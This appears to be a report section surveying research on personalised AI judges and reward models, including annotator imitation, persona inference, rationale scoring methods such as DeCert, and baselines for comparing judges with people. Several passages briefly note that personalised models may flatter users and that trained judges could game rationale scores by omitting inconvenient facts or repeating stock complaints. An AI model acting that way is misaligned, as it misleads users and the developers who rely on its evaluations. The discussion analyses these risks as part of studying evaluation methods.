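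### Learning how four people explain their labels

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, by Beiduo Chen and colleagues, extends this approach to explanations. It uses two labelling tasks, neither of which involves comparing AI responses. One comes from VariErr, the inference dataset whose four annotators explained every label. In the other, four annotators scored from −5 to 5 how closely two questions paraphrase each other, and explained each score.

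The researchers first checked whether each person's explanations had stable traits that a model could learn, by training a classifier to identify who wrote an explanation. Explanations of the same item resemble one another because they discuss the same sentences, so the researchers turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the item's vector. The classifier then identified the author of a single VariErr explanation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.4% when the researchers averaged the vectors of fifty explanations by the same person, because averaging cancels out most of the subject matter and leaves the person's habits.

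People therefore explain their labels in stable ways, but a single explanation is only weak evidence of this pattern. This makes scoring difficult because a generative reward model writes one rationale at a time.

To imitate an annotator, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on that person's labels and explanations, about 250 to 280 of them for VariErr. They then continued with a method they call cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO). For each item, the target annotator's answer z⁺ is the preferred text and another annotator's answer z⁻ is the rejected one. On VariErr both answers have the same label, so the model has to learn from the explanations. The loss for each pair is

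L = −log logistic(β[r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)]), where r(z) = log π(z) − log π_ref(z)

Here π(z) is the probability the model assigns to text z, π_ref(z) is the probability it assigned before this stage of training, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss and falls as the target's answer gains probability relative to the other person's.

The rejected text is a reasonable answer, but it comes from another annotator. To train a judge for Ben, a developer would label "far too long" as preferred and "misses what the asker needs" as rejected, then swap the labels to train one for Cem.

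The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For the "author" columns, another language model read each generated answer and picked the most similar of the four annotators' real answers to the same item. Guessing would identify the intended author 25% of the time.

| Method | Inference: label | Inference: author | Paraphrase: exact score | Paraphrase: author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
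| Prompt with annotator's number only | 47.2% | 23.7% | 29.2% | 23.7% |
| Prompt with 50 past answers | 53.5% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 46.3% |
| Prompt with a written profile | 49.2% | 24.0% | 27.8% | 36.0% |
| Prompt with both | 54.5% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then CAPO | 62.7% | 32.8% | 45.5% | 56.0% |

Fine-tuning predicted labels much better than prompting did on the inference task, and CAPO made the answers somewhat easier to recognise, though 32.8% is still not far above chance. Groups of answers were much easier to attribute. Given twenty inference answers, a classifier assigned the intended annotator an average probability of 0.87 after CAPO, 0.85 after fine-tuning alone and 0.49 with the best prompt. Prompting much larger models narrowed the gap, particularly on labels, but didn't consistently improve the imitation.

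### Reasons or writing style?

A judge can sound like Ben without giving his reason. For example, "Far too informal" is worded as he would word it, but it is a different complaint from his. The four VariErr annotators do differ in style. One writes the longest explanations, and another uses "I" and words like "might" most often.

Beiduo Chen and colleagues tested the role of style by removing from the vectors everything a linear model could predict from features such as length, punctuation, hedging and first-person words. Their classifier still identified the human author of 98% of the groups on VariErr and all of them on the paraphrase task. The annotators therefore differ in more than these markers, although the procedure might not remove a favourite phrase. With the generated answers, removing the markers reduced CAPO's advantage over fine-tuning, especially on the paraphrase task, so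 part of what CAPO had taught the model was style. The researchers describe the result as a mixture of how people frame an item and how they write.

One example shows how closely the model can imitate an annotator. The premise is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane", and the hypothesis is "I truly think the prior situation shows history repeats itself." The annotator objected that the context doesn't specify what shows that history repeats itself. The fine-tuned model's output didn't include this objection and stated that both sentences suggest history repeats itself. After CAPO, the output included the objection that the context doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks.

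The researchers count this as closer to the annotator. Both reasons concern a detail that the premise doesn't support, but the details are different. Without "truly" in the hypothesis, the model's objection would lose most of its force, while the annotator's would stand. On VariErr, the overlap in wording with the annotators' real explanations was almost the same for CAPO (0.281) as for fine-tuning alone (0.283). Two people who compared 50 outputs ranked CAPO first, but they judged similarity of style and of perspective together.

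Sarumi and colleagues modelled the same four annotators with a classifier that predicts each person's labels and a second model that writes the explanation. The second model receives the classifier's predicted probabilities in one version and the classifier's internal representation of the item and the annotator in the other. The generated explanations averaged 0.51 and 0.53 respectively for similarity in meaning to the real ones, where 1 would be identical.

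The models were far better at giving a person's label than at reproducing that person's explanation. Macro-F1 for the labels, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was 92.3 and 93.9, compared with 70.5 for an earlier classifier without explanations. The explanations probably didn't cause this gain, though Sarumi and colleagues credit them for it. In the first version the explanation model can't affect the classifier, and in the second the classifier stays frozen while the explanation model learns.

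### Inferring criteria from past choices

Most preference datasets contain no explanations to imitate, so a personalised judge has to work out a person's reasons from their choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem preference attribution.

SynthesizeMe has a language model guess which response a user preferred in past pairs and why, then discards the reasoning that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this process ten times and keeps the set of reasoning that best predicts the user's other choices. The model then writes a persona, a short description of what the user seems to want, and selects some of the user's past choices to show the judge alongside it.

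The researchers tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, and PRISM, a dataset focused on values and controversial subjects. They kept pairs on which AI judges disagreed, so accuracy is low throughout. With Llama 3.3 70B, the judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 56.7% with no information about the user, 53.7% with only the persona and 62.0% with only past choices. Adding the persona to the past choices made no difference. On PRISM, past choices alone also did best, at 57.8%. The persona, which is the readable part of the method, helped a smaller model on Chatbot Arena but gave the largest one no measurable benefit.

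PRISM users had also written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. A language model compared the personas with these statements and judged that 56.1% strongly matched what their user had written. When the researchers paired personas with random users, about 46% to 47% still matched. Many of the personas must therefore have been generic enough to fit almost anyone.

#### Training a personalised judge

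In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a generative reward model for this task. The model takes a user's past choices, any stated preferences, and the new prompt and responses. It writes a persona suited to the occasion, since the same person may want short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. It then derives weighted criteria from the persona, scores each response against them, and picks the one with the higher total.

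The model first learns from evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, after a filter has removed unsuitable ones. In the next stage it has to infer the user's stated preferences from a limited number of past choices, and receives

reward = 0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × verdict

The verdict score is 1 if the response the user chose gets the higher total and 0 otherwise. The coverage score, from 0 to 1, is an AI judge's rating of how well the evaluation covers the preferences that the user stated, or that a language model wrote in their place. A last stage adds more difficult pairs and drops the coverage score.

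The reference for P-GenRM's rationale is therefore a person's general account of what they want. If Ben had written that he likes short answers, the reference would favour brevity as the reason on every pair, even one where he chose a response for its accuracy.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Judge shown the user's past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
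| Bradley-Terry model, not personalised | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 evaluations | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The fairest comparison is with the Bradley-Terry model, which was also trained on these sources but made the same prediction for every user. P-GenRM beat it by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. The coverage score accounts for little of this. Without it, accuracy at the end of the second stage fell from 71.1% to 70.2% on Chatbot Arena, a drop smaller than the standard errors, and from 63.8% to 62.7% on PRISM, a drop not much larger than them. Pinyi Zhang and colleagues didn't ask users whether the rationales matched their own reasons.

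Related methods differ mainly in where the criteria come from. In *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) have a model explain a user's past choices between images, and then derive criteria for the next pair from those explanations. In *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the judge a stated preference and train it to write a critique before a score. For instance, a user who is uncomfortable sharing their live location may also object to a service that logs their arrivals. A language model wrote the critiques used for training, so they show what such a user might object to, not what any real user objected to.

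#### Value profiles

A written description of a person necessarily leaves things out. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much. A language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a value profile, a description of the values that might explain them. A second model learns to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. The share of useful information that the profile keeps is

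share kept = (L_none − L_profile) / (L_none − L_ratings)

Each L is the average log loss on held-out ratings, measured with no information about the person, with the profile, or with the past ratings themselves. With invented losses of 1.00, 0.93 and 0.90, the profile would give 0.07 of the 0.10 reduction in loss that the past ratings give, or 70%.

The best profiles kept over 70% on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. The study also included chat preferences from PRISM, but there were too few ratings to draw a firm conclusion.

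In the VariErr experiments, profiles alone barely helped. An important difference is that Sorensen and colleagues trained the second model to use profiles, whereas Beiduo Chen and colleagues only put them in a prompt. It may also be that a profile can preserve someone's ratings but lose how they would explain them.

### Adding the annotator's own reasons

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for preference data. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 comparisons of chatbot responses, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and could choose either response or neutral. They then watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers gave an AI judge one to eight of an annotator's past comparisons, with or without the spoken reasons, and had it predict that annotator's verdicts on new pairs.

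| What the judge saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past verdicts and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past verdicts and a log of clicks and reading | 45.7% | 49.2% |

These are averages over four models. The recommended setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, gained 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness over the same model with no examples. Examples from the person whose verdicts were being predicted also worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 and 4.4 points. So people's reasons for their earlier verdicts contained some information about their later verdicts, even though people can be mistaken about why they chose.

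The gains are still small. The method did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts a person's most frequent verdict. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method predicted the annotator's verdict 36% to 37% of the time, compared with a third for a random choice among the three options and zero for a judge that always gives the majority verdict. Accuracy was also lower for people who often disagreed with the majority, who most need a personalised judge.

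All four models are well behind current ones. He and colleagues also didn't ask annotators to repeat their judgments later, so it is unclear how accurate any judge could be. Collecting the spoken reasons took about five times as long per item as collecting the log, which makes it expensive for a large group.

### Describing people by their demographics

It would be much easier to tell a judge an annotator's age, gender, race and education. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, using 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people.

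Demographic details improved the predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data. An arbitrary identification number for each person helped much more, and adding the details to the number made no substantial difference. The details didn't help for people with no ratings in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues found that most of the benefit of the demographic details came from annotators with a unique combination of attributes. If only one annotator is a woman in her early forties with a particular background and degree, that description identifies her just as an identification number would.

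Sarumi and colleagues were probably limited in what they could learn from their annotators' demographics, because three of the four were Chinese master's students in their early to mid-twenties.

The results for preference verdicts are similar. On PRISM, demographic details raised the accuracy of the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge from 52.0% to 53.0%, while past choices raised it to 56.2%. Value profiles contained more useful information than demographics in every comparison except the political opinion survey, where party affiliation is a strong predictor.

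Stereotyping would be a problem even if the predictions were better. If a judge were told only that Ann was 60 and had a degree, it might write that educated older readers value thorough answers. It could predict her vote correctly and still attribute to her a reason based on a generalization about other people.

Judges that infer a persona from behaviour can make the same mistake. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) found that methods that settle on one interpretation tend to reduce ambiguous behaviour to a stereotype, for example by treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. The paper recommends keeping several hypotheses about the person. P-GenRM similarly averages evaluations based on different inferred criteria, but a reader who wants one rationale would still have to choose among them.

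Descriptions of users can also change a reward model's scores in arbitrary ways. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gave three reward models the same responses with different user profiles. Adding a profile raised one model's scores and lowered those of the other two. The paper concludes that scores should not depend on the user. A personalised judge can't follow that principle, but using one requires some evidence that its scores move in the direction the user would want.

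### People with little history

Demographics are appealing partly because a new user has no past choices to learn from. Each VariErr annotator's adapter needed hundreds of explained labels, and a developer would have to train and store a separate adapter for every person. A single adapter for all four annotators distinguished between them much less well.

Prompted judges need less data from each annotator. SynthesizeMe with the 70-billion-parameter model beat the unpersonalised judge on Chatbot Arena after five past choices, and gained almost 0.8 points with each further choice. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, most of the benefit came from the first four examples.

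A developer can also use the preferences of similar people. P-GenRM groups users into 50 clusters and can evaluate a response as several similar users might. Using only those other users gave 66.9% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, well below the results from the person's own history. Their preferences are more useful as a supplement to that history, as in the averaged results in the table.

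How well borrowing works probably depends on how many kinds of disagreement there are. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into just two groups, the groups kept 60% of the useful information about toxicity ratings and 51% of the information about political opinions. Groups were much less informative about hate speech and moral judgments. If annotators of chat responses differed mainly in how much detail they like, a few questions could be enough to assign a new user to a group. But Ben and Cem might end up in the same group because they vote alike, and Cem would then be assigned Ben's reason.

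### When a rationale fits the choices but not the person

Different reasons can fit one person's past votes, just as they can fit a split between annotators. If every response Ben has preferred so far was shorter than the alternative and had no numbered list, "Ben likes short answers" and "Ben dislikes lists" would predict his vote on the necklace pair equally well. But Ben would not recognise a dislike of lists as his reason.

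Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, found an extreme version of this problem at Netflix. They gave a language model a user's viewing history and a row of recommended titles, and had it argue both that the user would play something from the row and that the user would skip it. They removed every pair in which either argument misdescribed a title, invented an event or made up a trait, which left 960 of the 1,246 pairs (77%).

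In one case, the user's recent viewing was light-hearted, which suggested that they would play the recommended romantic comedies. Over the longer term they had preferred more intense dramas, which suggested that they would skip the comedies, and they did. Both arguments were based on accurate facts about the user's viewing, so checking those facts could not have shown which was right.

Ziabari and colleagues then trained a model to prefer the argument that matched what each user had done. Its macro-F1 was 32% higher than the untrained model's and matched that of Netflix's existing system. This is good evidence that training on behaviour can teach a model which considerations predict a choice. It is weaker evidence about why users made their choices, since a user may have skipped the row because they were tired or had already seen the films.

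Some guessing is unavoidable. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports that only 24% to 31% of models' claims about users were supported by the information the models had, and argues that a system without unsupported inferences would hardly be personalised. It recommends making clear which claims are guesses. A rationale for Ben could say that he has usually chosen the shorter response and that length is probably his reason here too. Ben could then correct it, although people sometimes accept explanations of choices they never made.

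### Whose view counts when one model serves many

A judge that can take Ann's, Ben's or Cem's view must still choose one when it supplies the reward for a shared model. In jury learning, the developer makes this choice and could reverse the necklace verdict by changing who sits on the jury. This seems to give the developer a lot of discretion over what the model learns to prefer.

One reply is that developers already have this discretion. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority voting also selects whose view counts, and that in tasks such as judging toxicity it tends to favour a Western, white and male perspective. A developer who hires three annotators and keeps the majority label has chosen a jury without saying so. Naming the jurors makes the choice easier to criticise but doesn't show that it is right.

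Another reply is to give each user a personal reward model instead of training one set of preferences for everyone, so that people like Ben get short answers and people like Ann get long ones. This works well for length and format, but is less attractive where a user wants flattery or dangerous instructions. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalised models may learn to give people the answers they most want to hear, and recommend running them alongside systems that enforce fixed ethical rules. On matters covered by those rules, the developer's view would override the user's.

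Personal reward models also need the views of users, who are usually not the annotators. The person who asked about gold and silver necklaces, for example, is neither Ben nor Cem. A judge that has learned Ben's reasons can explain why Ben would prefer Response 2, but that explanation helps the asker only if the developer has some evidence that the asker shares Ben's preferences.

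## Checking rationales when there is no single reference

A developer without a reference can still reject some of the rationales a judge writes. Ann, Ben and Cem can each give an acceptable rationale for the necklace pair, but some rationales for it are bad whichever annotator reads them.

| What to check | A rationale that fails |
|---|---|
| Whether the facts it cites are true | "Response 2 is better because it goes through more factors." |
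| Whether it contradicts itself | "Response 1 covers everything the asker needs, but leaves out the most important thing." |
| Whether its reasons support the verdict | "Response 1 is more useful and easier to read, so Response 2 is better." |
| Whether it compares both responses | "Response 2 is better because it is polite." |

Ben's rationale passes all four checks once it includes the fact that Response 2 is much shorter, and Ann's rationale for Response 1 can pass them too. Cem's rationale passes only if it includes the claim that Response 2 comes closer to meeting the asker's need. A developer can therefore reject many rationales without deciding which annotator is right.

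### How DeCert scores a rationale

DeCert, the training method in *Judging the Justification*, turns checks like these into a score. It needs a label for each pair but no reference rationale. The judge has to write in a fixed form. For each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, it makes a checkable statement about each response and names a winner or a tie. It then gives an overall verdict. DeCert scores the result from 0 to 1 in three ways:

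1. **Soundness.** A language model checks whether each statement is true and whether each conclusion follows from the statements before it. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest statement it depends on.
2. **Coverage.** GPT-4o-mini reads the prompt and both responses, but not the rationale or verdict, and lists up to six issues that should affect the choice, with a weight for each. The score is the weighted share of these issues that the rationale's valid claims address. Each claim can match only one issue.
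3. **Decision support.** DeCert adds up the criteria the verdict's response wins and subtracts those it loses, using fixed weights. If the rationale hasn't established who wins on a criterion, DeCert assumes that the other response does.

The overall quality score is the geometric mean:

quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

A zero on any of the three therefore gives a quality score of zero.

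In one pair, a user asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answers about 6.62 hours, while Response B makes a unit conversion error and answers about five minutes. Two sampled rationales choose A. The first identifies the conversion error and scores 0.98. The second describes B's answer as "factually correct", prefers A largely for its presentation, and scores 0.49. Both get full marks for decision support because their stated comparisons favour A, but the second scores lower on soundness (0.23 against 0.94) and coverage (0.5 against 1).

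#### Ranking rationales with the same verdict

For each training pair, the researchers sampled eight judgments, three from GPT-4o and five from the small model Qwen3-8B. They ranked them by

total = (verdict + 0.5 × quality) / 1.5

where the verdict counts 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. A correct verdict with a worthless rationale scores 0.67, while a wrong verdict with a perfect rationale scores only 0.33.

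If some verdicts are right and others wrong, the judge learns to prefer the highest-scoring judgment to the lowest. If all eight are right, only the rationales differ, and the researchers train on the best and worst if their quality scores differ by more than 0.25. If all eight are wrong, they use none of the judgments. So if the label on the necklace pair is Response 2, a judgment that agrees with Ann can only serve as an example of what to avoid, however good its reasons.

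The researchers trained two small models on HelpSteer3-Preference and compared them with versions trained only on verdicts.

| Model and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, outcome-only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeCert | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, DeCert | 76.2% | 52.0% |

In the last column, a judge counts as correct only if it chooses the right response whichever one appears first. The researchers also tested the same-verdict pairs separately. Adding them to outcome-only training raised the share of RM-Bench pairs judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%, though some of that gain may come from having more training examples.

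The rationales also improved. The share of reasons that don't follow from what came before fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, and the share that praise one response without comparing it with the other fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. DeCert's rationales also matched annotators' reasons better, although the method never trains on those reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.206 for the untrained judge, 0.221 after training without the same-verdict pairs, and 0.262 after training with them.

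Another test changed one response so that an important issue no longer applied, or applied differently. The Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of 1,000 such pairs, compared with 64.5% before training. This is some evidence that the judge reads the responses instead of repeating a stock explanation, but the researchers don't claim that its rationales describe what caused its verdicts.

#### Where the score goes wrong

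The researchers also tested the score by altering 2,000 rationales. The score dropped noticeably for 89.5% of those with invented evidence and 92% of those with a reversed verdict. It was less sensitive to omissions, dropping for only 67.4% of rationales with a key issue removed.

The score also fell for 16.5% of rationales when the researchers added a true, secondary advantage of the losing response. The instructions encourage judges to mention such strengths, but a judge trained on this score could learn that leaving them out is slightly safer. On the necklace pair, that would mean leaving out what Ann likes about Response 1.

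Coverage is the least convincing part of the score. On 500 examples, GPT-4o-mini listed 29% of the issues that human annotators had identified, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched a human one. GPT-4o found hardly any more of the human issues. A rationale can therefore lose marks for omitting something that no annotator mentioned. DeCert has no reference rationale, but its list of issues, written by a language model, works much like one.

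### Whether a reader can recover the verdict

A consistent rationale can still support a verdict that people reject. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 2,205 comparisons of AI responses in seven languages. For each comparison, an annotator chose the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve AI judges then did the same.

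The researchers measured how similar the judges' rationales were to the human ones in wording and meaning, how much of the human reasoning they covered, and how often they contradicted it. They also used a language-inference model to identify which verdict each rationale implied, and compared that verdict with the judge's actual verdict and the annotator's.

Different judges scored highest on these measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales most often implied its own verdict (86.9%). Claude Sonnet 4's rationales covered the most human reasoning (39.3%) but implied its verdict only 70.9% of the time.

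Readers checked a sample of 390 judge rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu. They had to say which response each rationale favoured without seeing the prompt or the responses. When the judge had disagreed with the annotator, readers identified the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the annotator's from 2%. In most of the remaining cases they couldn't tell. A clear argument for a verdict is therefore very weak evidence that people would agree with the verdict. Readers would also easily see that the rationale about bulleted lists in the frozen presenter example favours Response A.

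A judge could make its verdict easy to recover just by stating it in the rationale. When Mikhailov and colleagues masked explicit statements of preference, the inference model still recovered the judge's verdict from 59% of the rationales for rejected verdicts, so most of these rationales did contain an argument for the verdict.

The annotators' reasons were more informative about whether they would accept a verdict. Rationales covered 36% to 39% of the human reasoning when the verdict matched the annotator's, and 21% to 23% when it didn't. But each comparison had only one annotator, with a second person reviewing the work, so a judge marked wrong for preferring a longer answer may have given a rationale that another annotator would have written. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that people can justify a preference in many valid ways, and that the human rationales may leave some out.

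### Scoring against several people's reasons

A developer with several annotators' reasons can keep each person's list separate and score a judge's rationale by the share of each list it contains. Suppose the judge's only reason is "Response 1 is too long". If that is also Ben's only reason, and Cem doesn't give it, the rationale scores 1 against Ben and 0 against Cem. The average score is 0.5, and the best match is 1.

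| Rationale | Against Ben | Against Cem | Average | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Response 1 is too long" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Response 1 is too long and misses what the asker needs" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The second rationale, with a penalty for unmatched reasons | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Averaging rewards reasons that many annotators share, but it also rewards a judge for listing every complaint anyone might have, as in the second row. The last row applies a standard penalty, the F1 score. Half of the judge's reasons match Ben's (a precision of 0.5) and it gives all of his reasons (a recall of 1), so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. The longer list still scores higher than the single reason, which averages 0.5, even though neither Ben nor Cem believes both of the list's reasons.

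Best match with a penalty avoids this problem, because the single reason scores 1 and the list scores 0.67. A rationale counts as good if it matches any one annotator's view, which suits a pair with several acceptable explanations. However, the judge can exploit this by always giving the most common complaint. If each annotator independently has a 20% chance of objecting to length, "too long" will match at least one of three annotators on 49% of pairs and at least one of five on 67%, so adding annotators makes the test easier. A bad reason also passes if just one careless annotator gave it.

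Taking the lowest score instead would require a rationale to include something for every annotator, which would encourage long lists even more. The checks on facts and contradictions still help under any of these rules, since they can catch a stock complaint about length when the response isn't long.

The developer also has to decide whether to include Ann. Including her lowers the first rationale's average to one third and leaves its best match at 1. But a rationale for Response 1 could then also get a best match of 1, so the best-match score would no longer favour either verdict.

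### Asking for every acceptable answer

So far this report has treated each annotator as having one verdict and one main reason, but a person can find several answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most annotation tasks use forced choice, where the annotator has to pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, which contains every option the annotator considers reasonable.

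Suppose annotators label a comment as toxic or not toxic, with no definition of "toxic" in the instructions. They all rate both answers as reasonable, but choose "toxic" when forced to pick one. One judge also rates both answers as reasonable but picks "not toxic", so its agreement with the annotators is zero even though it gave the same ratings. A second judge rates only "toxic" as reasonable and gets a perfect score.

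Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the task tells people what to do when several options seem right, for example, to choose "maybe". Ann's vote is ambiguous in the same way, because she would vote for Response 1 whether she considered Response 2 acceptable or a clear mistake.

Guerdan and colleagues report that, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges picked by validation with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets. In the preprint's main example, toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small second to last. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

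That reversal depends on an assumption. The toxicity dataset contains only forced choices, so the researchers had to estimate what share of the people who didn't choose "toxic" would still have considered it reasonable. In an early version of the analysis, Claude matched people's decisions to keep or remove comments more often than Mistral Small when this share was 20% (68% against 52%). At 30%, Mistral Small was ahead, 84% to 55%. The example shows that the choice of question can change which judge looks best, but only real response sets could show which judge is better.

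Annotators could likewise mark every rationale they would accept, much as VariErr's annotators judged one another's explanations. Scoring each rationale by the share of people who accept it would reward reasons that both sides recognise, such as the shorter reading time of Response 2, but also remarks too bland to dispute, such as "the two responses differ in length". Asking a reader to recover the verdict from the rationale would filter out that remark, since it favours neither response.

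### Comparing a judge with a person

Any of these scores needs a baseline. If one annotator's reasons seldom match another's, a low score may be the best a judge can do. The baseline also has to be fair, because comparing a judge with a pooled label can make the judge look better than people.

Suppose people and a judge each choose the better response 80% of the time, independently of one another. Two people agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). But a majority of three people is right about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with that majority on about 74% of pairs. This higher agreement rate makes the judge seem better than people, although it is only as accurate as they are. A fourth person compared with the same majority would also score about 74%.

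He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in three software-engineering tasks, where people rated code or text about code. When raters judged how well messages explained a change, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label on the most disputed messages was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), while the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40. When the researchers instead compared each rater with the pooled ratings of the others, human agreement rose to 0.57. The remaining gap with GPT-4 was small enough to be due to chance.

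Looking only at divisive items creates a second problem. The raters' agreement with each other is bound to be low on those items, which were chosen because the raters disagreed, but an outsider's agreement with the raters doesn't have to fall as far. On the most divisive code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. When Junda He and colleagues put a held-out human in the judge's place, that person also appeared "superhuman", beating the baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.

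Over all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out human on every criterion, though not always significantly. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better than those judges. These are ratings of single items, so the size of the gap may be different for preference pairs, but the problem with the baseline would be the same.

It would also affect scores for rationales. A judge that repeats Ben's reason averages 0.5 against Ben and Cem, while Ben scores 0 against Cem. The judge looks better than a human only because its references include the person it agrees with. It is also hard to say whether recovering 40% of the points in HelpSteer3-Preference is poor without knowing how many of the other annotators' points a single annotator would make.

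#### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the held-out comparison into a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. They leave out each annotator in turn and compare how well the model and that person represent the rest of the group, correcting for the number of tests. If the model beats enough of the annotators, they consider the replacement justified.

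Suppose a judge chooses Response 2 on the necklace pair, as Ben and Cem did. When Ann is left out, the judge matches both remaining annotators and Ann matches neither. When Ben or Cem is left out, that annotator and the judge each match one of the other two. The judge does at least as well as every annotator because it sides with the majority. If it did so on many pairs, it could be a good substitute for a typical annotator while never representing Ann.

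A developer could run the same test on reasons, using a measure of how well two rationales match. But annotators who gave very different reasons would match one another poorly, so a judge could score higher than they do by offering a few common complaints. Passing would show that the judge's reasons were more typical than a person's, not that they were better.

### When sound reasons conflict

In 225 PRIMEAPE comparisons, about 10% of the total, the annotator preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another. Even a judge that gets every fact right in these cases has to decide which criterion matters more.

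DeCert makes that decision in advance. For general prompts, its weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose that, in a rationale for Response 2, the necklace responses tie on correctness and following instructions, Response 1 is more complete, and Response 2 is clearer because it is short. The margin for Response 2 is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10. DeCert converts a margin m to a decision-support score of (1 + m)/2, which here is 0.45. If completeness were also a tie in the rationale, the margin would be +0.15 and the score 0.575.

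The franker rationale scores lower on decision support because the person it describes gives brevity more weight than DeCert does. Swapping the completeness and clarity weights with each other would raise its score to 0.55. The soundness check might catch a false tie, but it cannot test whether 0.25 and 0.15 are the right weights.

The other methods don't supply the weights either. Ann and Ben can cite the same word counts correctly, and a reader can tell from their rationales that she prefers Response 1 and he prefers Response 2. Collecting more annotators' reasons would show how many people weigh length as Ben does, but not whether they are right to.
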